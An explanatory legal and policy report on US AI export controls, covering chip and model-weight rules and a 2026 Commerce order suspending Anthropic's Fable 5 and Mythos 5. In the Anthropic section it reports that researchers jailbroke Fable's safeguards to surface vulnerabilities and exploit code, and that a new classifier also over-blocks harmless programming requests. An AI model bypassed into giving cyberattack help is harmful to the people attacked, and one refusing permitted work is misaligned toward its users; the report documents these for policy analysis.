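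Opponents of the controls can argue that they have failed at what matters. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. If a Chinese model is only months behind and anyone can download it, China's military and every other government can use it. To them, a few months' delay seems a small benefit in exchange for lost sales, quarrels with allies and a Chinese chip industry that will never depend on American suppliers again.

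Supporters can reply that a few months may be valuable. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag in cyber ability as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A military or an economy that wants to run millions of copies of a model also needs chips for each of them, and China's disadvantage in running models at that scale is far larger than a few months. That disadvantage will grow if the stockpiled memory runs out and the rule on rentals holds.

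Supporters of the controls have the stronger evidence on chips. Their case that the controls have already slowed Chinese models is weaker, because it relies on developers' statements and on a comparison with a hypothetical China that has millions more chips. A delay of some months is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out a smaller one. Models released in 2027 will be more informative than anything so far, because Chinese developers will be training them after the stockpiles, the large rentals and much of the distillation have become harder to replace.

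## The 2025 control on model weights and its removal

Chip controls make it harder to train a model, but someone who obtains a trained model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), which included a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful private models. BIS never enforced the rule and has since repealed it, but it contained the only control-list entry for model weights that the United States has ever written.

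### The country tiers

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement for some countries. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally receive chips in those countries without a licence. Licence applications for the D:5 countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.

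Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. A government that gave Washington security assurances could double its quota. A single buyer could also receive about 1,700 H100s a year outside the quota, and data-centre companies that accepted strict security conditions could receive many more.

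### What 4E091 covered

The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners.

An exception allowed companies from the United States and the 18 partners to receive the weights in any country except Macau and the D:5 group, if they met security conditions. Microsoft could therefore have kept a controlled model in its own data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian bank would have needed a licence for the same weights and was unlikely to get one. The bank could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

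### Counting to 10^26

BIS chose training operations as a stand-in for a model's ability. Developers can estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

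6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

Such a model would have been just over the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models at the time, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That fits BIS's statement in January 2025 that it knew of no open-weight model above 10^26.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold, but it competed with much more expensive models. The number of operations is therefore only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. A developer could also distil a model above the threshold into one below it, by training the smaller model on the larger one's answers.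 The count included fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but not the collection of training data, so it is unclear whether producing those answers would have counted. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

The effective threshold could also rise, because 4E091 exempted any private model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a private model when a better one was free to download. In 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the frontier, so the entry would have covered little more than the newest private models.

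### Published and fine-tuned models

Publishing model weights was exempt from the control, however powerful the model. A developer could have publicly posted the weights of a model trained with 10^27 operations, but would have needed a licence to email them privately to a company in São Paulo. The exemption followed from the EAR's general exclusion of published technology and software, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights.

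BIS gave practical reasons too. It judged open-weight models less powerful than the best private ones, and thought that "for now" the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. Independent researchers can test open models for dangers, and small companies can build products on them (BIS's example was translation apps).

The rule let people train an open model further without making it a controlled item, provided the additional training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. Suppose a company took an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 1.5 × 10^25 for medical questions. The total, 1.05 × 10^26, is above the control threshold, but the company could have kept its version private and exported it without a licence. If the original model had been private, the company's version would have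 been controlled.

### Models trained abroad

A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced outside the United States, in effect treating them as the product of a data centre. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule applied if the data centre or a "major component" of it was itself subject to US export controls, as advanced AI chips are.

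Under the rule, an Emirati company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own office in Singapore. It could not have avoided this requirement by finishing the training on uncontrolled chips, because the control also covered later versions of the model. The rule might even have covered models trained on Huawei's processors, since SMIC makes them partly with American equipment, but BIS would have had little hope of enforcing it in China.

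The rule also included a warning for American cloud companies whose foreign customers train models on servers in the United States. If the customer was from outside the partner countries and the model would reach the threshold, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for helping with an illegal export.

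### The security conditions

The exception for trusted companies required them to protect the weights in three ways, by January 2026:

- The building had to meet the US government's standard for highly sensitive cloud systems, with a yearly outside audit. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used, with a limit on how fast data could leave through each connection.
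- Staff needed vetting. Anyone who had worked for a Chinese government body, intelligence service or military was ineligible for unescorted access, and former employees of Chinese companies needed extra checks.

The limit on data applied to any connection fast enough to carry out all the weights within six months. A company could offer access over such a connection only through a narrow, reviewed interface. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the cut-off would be about 63,000 bytes per second (10^12 ÷ (1.58 × 10^7)). One user reading an answer receives a few hundred bytes per second, but a service with a thousand simultaneous users would exceed the cut-off. That service could continue through an ordinary question-and-answer interface if the company had secured the interface against attempts to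 extract the model.

These conditions covered only weights stored abroad. Most leading developers keep their best models in the United States, where the rule required no security measures.

### When the control ended

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm note *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (Thompson Hine, 2025) called this a rescission in its headline, but its text explained that a formal notice was still to come. A year later the Harvard Law Review essay still dated the rescission to May 2025.

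That date is legally wrong because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May, reports the Commerce Department's explanation that it had only begun the repeal process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded that the rule remained "legally in effect" and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

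BIS had tried to complete the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule that winter. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), and withdrew it on 13 March, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS then planned a formal rescission by the end of the fiscal year in September. BIS repealed the rule seven weeks after that date, in its November 2026 rule on rented chips, which, according to Morrison Foerster, also removed 4E091.

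So 4E091 was still law in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models. As late as 7 August, the exception for 4E091 weights still appeared in *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay called it unlikely that the department could have classified Anthropic's models on the control list, on the grounds that the entry was gone. The entry was still available, but it would have been a poor basis for an order about hosted access, which the 2025 rule had deliberately left uncontrolled.

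Exporters faced legal uncertainty during the 18 months between the announcement and the repeal. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies making "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A company that sent controlled weights to a Brazilian customer in July 2025, for example, would have broken a rule that was in force, and the government generally has five years to seek a penalty. But the company would have a strong defence, because the Commerce Department had publicly told its staff not to enforce the rule.

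### Why weights are harder to control than chips

A thief needs to copy a weights file only once, whereas a smuggler who wants 10,000 chips has to buy, relabel and ship them all, and each intercepted crate reduces what arrives. At one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection, a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send, and the owner may not notice the theft because they still have the original. BIS gave this as its reason for a presumption of denial. A single diversion could give a hostile group permanent use of the model and let it remove the safeguards.

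Someone who steals model weights still needs chips to run them. A one-terabyte model fits into the memory of 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can run a copy. That is enough for a small group planning a cyberattack, but a country that wants to offer the model to millions of people needs many thousands of chips. Chip controls therefore limit how widely stolen weights can be used, but do little to stop someone who needs only one copy.

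American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, some of whom work directly with model weights. The EAR treat weights as technology, so letting a Chinese citizen in San Francisco open the file is probably a deemed export to China, according to the Harvard Law Review. Without an exemption, developers would have had to get licences for these employees or keep them away from the weights. BIS therefore exempted permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the 18 partners. This was sensible for the industry, but it meant the licence requirement did nothing about insiders, who are among the people best placed to steal a model.

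### Whether a restriction can buy time

No government can recall model weights once a developer has published them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One is chips, which every user of an open model needs. Another is the period before publication, when the developer still has the only copy.

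Early controls can be useful even if they only delay a model's spread. BIS expected similar models to become available from foreign sources eventually, and wanted a "staged" spread that would leave time to study each generation and prepare defences. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had noted in its 2024 report on open weights that private models are good indicators of what open ones will later be able to do.

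This argument is fairly good for private weights, because an open-weight model may need months to reach the same level and a theft would eliminate that delay. It is much weaker as a reason to restrict American publication, since blocking a release would gain little time when stronger Chinese models are already available. The Trump administration has not tried to block such releases, and even its voluntary testing programme leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

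### Are weights speech?

If weights count as speech, the First Amendment limits the government's power to require a licence for publishing them. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before speaking. Such a system must have firm deadlines and prompt access to a court, and the EAR had neither. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed the rules in January 2000, so the ruling never became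 a binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley*, decided that April, is binding precedent in four states but is less sweeping. Officials had told Junger that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but might need a licence to post it online. The court protected source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. But it did not strike down the export rules. Because code also performs functions, the court said, the government may regulate those functions if it has a substantial interest in doing so and restricts no more speech than necessary.

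Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code does. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while a training process sets weights automatically. Nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers in order, so weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and often publish them as part of their research. A model's developers also make many choices about how it should answer, although they express those choices through training rather than by setting the weights directly.

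Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The present system would have to change considerably to meet the *Bernstein* standard, because the President has no deadline for deciding a disputed licence and ECRA excludes most judicial review.

4E091 would probably have survived a free-speech challenge even if weights count as speech. Because it exempted publication, it mainly restricted private transfers between companies, which look more like delivering a product than contributing to public debate. A ban on publishing weights would be much harder to defend.

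### What still restricts the transfer of weights

Without an entry of their own, unpublished weights now generally fall into EAR99, the residual category for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list. Most EAR99 exports need no licence. There are exceptions for embargoed countries such as Iran, for many companies on the Entity List, and for uses such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A model built for a specific controlled purpose, such as designing missile parts, could still fall under another entry. The general position for the unpublished weights of a frontier model appears to be as follows:

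| Transfer | Under 4E091 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To Microsoft's data centre in Brazil | No licence if the site is secure | No licence |
| To a Brazilian bank | Licence, presumption of denial | Normally no licence |
| To a Chinese company not on the Entity List | Licence, presumption of denial | Normally no licence |
| To Huawei | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence |
| Publication online | No licence | No licence |

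The removal of 4E091 also widens a gap in the rule on rented chips. That rule seems not to cover chips rented in Virginia, for example, and a Chinese company that trains a model on them can now normally download the weights to Beijing without a licence. The conditions on H200 sales restrict some transfers of weights by cloud providers, but only for models trained on the exported H200s.

Stealing model weights remains a crime under trade-secret and computer-hacking laws, with up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Developers also have strong commercial reasons not to give their best weights to a Chinese competitor. If a developer planned to do so anyway, BIS could stop it with an "is informed" letter, but only if officials learned of the plan before the developer sent the weights.

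## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter restricting two Anthropic AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, which customers reached over the internet, even though Anthropic had no plan to send the weights abroad. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

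### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look useful for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

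Two days later, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent by phone and added that the cyber abilities of every leading model worried him, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

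At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models offline. Anthropic left them running. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Lutnick told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export of the models, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

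The licence requirement covered foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in California. American citizens and permanent residents could still use the models without a licence. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Applying for licences would not have helped much, because BIS designed its procedure for identifiable buyers, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

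### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this one was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version the next day. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official accused the company of "recklessness".

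In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials demanded in their first call that the company take Fable down but gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also dispute whether Amodei was hard to reach. An official said Anthropic had told the government he was at a wellness retreat. The source denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

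In both versions, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable offline, and the company did not do so before the letter came. The disagreement over a fix may be partly a misunderstanding. According to Nolan, Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards in general. Officials who thought the danger was urgent could have heard that as a refusal.

On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen the jailbreak reveal only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which is somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small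 Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's report did not demonstrate any dangerous ability that was unique to Mythos. But the tests don't show how far the bypass could have gone. The researchers may have stopped at simple flaws because those were enough to make their point, and officials had reason to ask what a more persistent user could get. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a great deal at stake. It says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

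In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, so any evaluation of the jailbreak must have been quick, although the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

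Officials may have had a further reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used Mythos, but could not say which group or how it gained access. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised this with the company. Without more evidence, the suspicion adds little to the case for the order.

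Some critics saw the order as retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, so hostility to Anthropic is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the administration only made a request to OpenAI, whereas it had sent Anthropic a letter threatening prosecution.

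### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. Working with the government, they trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

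On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Export controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

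A third letter withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. DW lists what the company had agreed to do in return:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters quote Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic does not keep its commitments. The settlement therefore covers more than the original order, which applied to two named models and no future ones. Anthropic also announced it would give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and computing power to test them.

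### The powers the letter cited

Lutnick's first letter cited two legal grounds, one in the EAR and one in ECRA. The EAR ground, section 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of "any item subject to the EAR". BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military-intelligence users, or be put to military-intelligence uses, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

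Mayer Brown's guide *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities give the finding some factual basis. It considers the order's breadth unprecedented, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries while the order covered every foreign person in the world. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer would not register under a Chinese name and might use an account in Canada. That is a reasonable argument for checking foreign customers more closely, but it does little to justify barring a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic employs and has already vetted.

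The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used this power, according to an export control expert cited by Dawn. The statute's examples of interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required, which a letter can do. But the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment.

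Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had completed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but section 4817 requires the interagency process before the power can be used, so this ground looks weak unless the government had identified the technology earlier.

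For foreign persons inside the United States, the order relied on the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, giving a Canadian engineer in San Francisco access to Mythos would be an export to Canada, which section 744.22 does not cover. The government would again have to argue that the technology might pass from Canada, or from the engineer, to a country that section covers.

### Are weights, answers and access exports?

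Both grounds apply only if somebody exports, reexports or transfers a controlled item. With a hosted model, the weights, the answers and the access itself might each qualify.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit, because they are the technology itself. If a foreign engineer at Anthropic opens the weights file, that is probably a deemed export. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on weights would have left the public service running. It would mainly have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from their work, including some who were needed to fix the jailbreak. The government seems to have recognised this problem, because it exempted those employees from the Mythos restriction on 26 June.

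The models' answers do cross borders, and some might be controlled. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items, which might cover an answer that helps someone build a controlled tool for cyberattacks but not a summary of a rental contract. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, as Fable's classifiers were meant to do. To justify a complete ban, the government has to argue that the classifiers were too unreliable and that only a shutdown would prevent the release of dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks the case for a blanket ban would depend on this factual question, on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

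The letter's wording also weakens this theory. It imposed a licence requirement on the two models without mentioning particular answers or saying which controlled items those answers might help produce. Anthropic also could not have released an answer it had not yet generated. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS does not treat theoretical or potential access to technology as a release.

The order cut off access, which is the hardest of the three to call an export. BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud computing, which were still on its website in June 2026, count against the order. Under them, remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked it. This is only moderately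 strong evidence, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's later conduct is better evidence, since even its November rule on rented chips did not define the rental as an export.

The government's best argument for treating access as a release is that access allows distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. With enough answers, the developer can reproduce part of what the weights contain without seeing them. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, so it could not easily dismiss the danger.

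One reply is that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation may be easier and more rewarding than reconstructing a program. Even so, the danger comes from customers who collect answers in bulk, and Anthropic could limit those customers without cutting off everyone else.

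The way the dispute ended also makes it less likely that distillation was the main reason for the order. The government lifted the controls once the new classifier was in place, but that classifier blocks certain cybersecurity requests and does not stop a company from collecting millions of answers about mathematics or programming.

Another reply is that section 734.7 of the EAR exempts published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a plausible defense for Anthropic. Fable is a doubtful case, because the public could use the model but not copy it or pass it on, and Mythos was available only to selected partners. The argument is stronger against the government's own theory that using Fable amounts to receiving the model. Under that theory, Anthropic had already released the model to anyone who opened an account, which begins to look like publication.

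Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have published a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. The government might also have used Treasury sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but these rest on IEEPA, which has its own exemption for informational materials. Under either approach, rules that Congress wrote for other purposes would have governed who may use a hosted model and what evidence the government needs to intervene.

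The order had a fairly strong legal basis for restricting foreign employees' access to model weights, but a weak one for restricting the public's access to Fable. Even so, a court might not have struck it down, because ECRA excludes most judicial review.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion's development team includes Canadians who work from Canada, so a version of Fable restricted to Americans would not have solved the company's problem. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

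Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, and also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In February, the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The casebook update *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026) describes that decision as applying a "reinvigorated" form of the doctrine.

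The question in the tariff case was whether the power to regulate imports includes the power to tax them. Legion's case raised a similar question, whether power over exports includes power over the use of a service. A shutdown that affects hundreds of millions of people seems important enough for the doctrine to apply. The government could reply that Congress gave it broad export powers to deal with threats to national security, and that a temporary letter about two models from one company is a much smaller step than a worldwide tariff.

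Legion also argued that the models and their outputs are informational materials under the Berman Amendment, like books and films. Fable's answers are mostly text, which supports this argument. But the Harvard Law Review essay describes the exemption in the Treasury's sanctions rules as one for preexisting materials, and a model's answer does not exist until a customer asks for it. Legion would also have had to persuade the court that the Berman Amendment applies to ECRA at all.

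The court never decided these questions. Legion dropped the lawsuit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The government had lifted the order a week after the complaint, before it had to defend its reading of "export" in court. It can therefore use the same reading again, and a future challenger will have no ruling to rely on. A short shutdown is also hard to challenge because it can do serious damage and end before a judge hears both sides.

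### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to keep government testing of AI models voluntary. The order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. It also called for a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A developer may then give the government access to the model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

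Section 3(c) of the executive order says that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). A Just Security analysis explains that the President could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without statutory authority, and the order invokes none.

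The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it limited what developers may share with foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the test questions classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the framework covers them.

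The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next test of how voluntary the arrangement was. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

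### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic, the secret framework and the delay of GPT-5.6 together work as a licensing system, although none of them creates one alone. Groups with quite different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the technology policy group Foundation for American Innovation, describes an involuntary system of advance approval. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, supported the executive order but warned on the day Trump signed it that classified benchmarks could turn voluntary review into gatekeeping.

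The strongest evidence that export controls make the framework hardly voluntary comes from government officials. One told Axios the day after the shutdown that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignore the executive order's process, and that the industry now knows this.

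Still, unlike under a licensing system, a developer breaks no law by releasing a powerful model without permission, unless it has received a letter. The threat rests on a legal theory that no court has accepted, so a developer that challenged it in court might win. But the developer would lose sales while the case lasted, and OpenAI's compliance suggests that few companies want to take that risk.

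A formal licence would protect developers better in some respects. BIS must give reasons when it intends to refuse an export licence, and the applicant can respond and appeal within fixed periods. OpenAI had no such rights when it agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, because its agreement was officially voluntary.

The government also has not said what standard it applies. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or they could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence, that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, is relevant only under the first standard.

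Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second standard, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late. The standard is also easier to apply, since officials need not know what every other model in the world can do. But it restricts American models while equivalent ones stay available. Kimi K2.7, which had found the same vulnerabilities, remained available from China throughout the shutdown. The case for a restriction was much stronger for an ability at the level of Mythos itself, which no Chinese model was known to have. Amazon's report left unclear which of these abilities the government was trying to control.

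### Reactions abroad

European politicians treated the shutdown as a warning about depending on American AI. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it, Nolan reports. The British MP Al Carns noted that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. According to The Next Web, the order also cut off the British government's AI Security Institute, which helps find flaws in American AI, partway through its tests of the models.

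The shutdown also undercut the American AI Exports Program, through which the administration wants allies to build on American technology. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the willingness to cut off all foreign use so abruptly showed that the program's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. A ministry now has a practical reason to choose a downloadable Chinese model over an American one, because nobody can withdraw weights the ministry already holds. So far the evidence of a shift to Chinese models is mostly politicians' statements, and purchasing decisions would be needed to confirm it.

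### Proposals for a graded response

In June the government chose between leaving Fable alone and, in effect, switching it off worldwide. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a law with a range of remedies:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to attackers | Narrower access and more logging |
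| Dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review |

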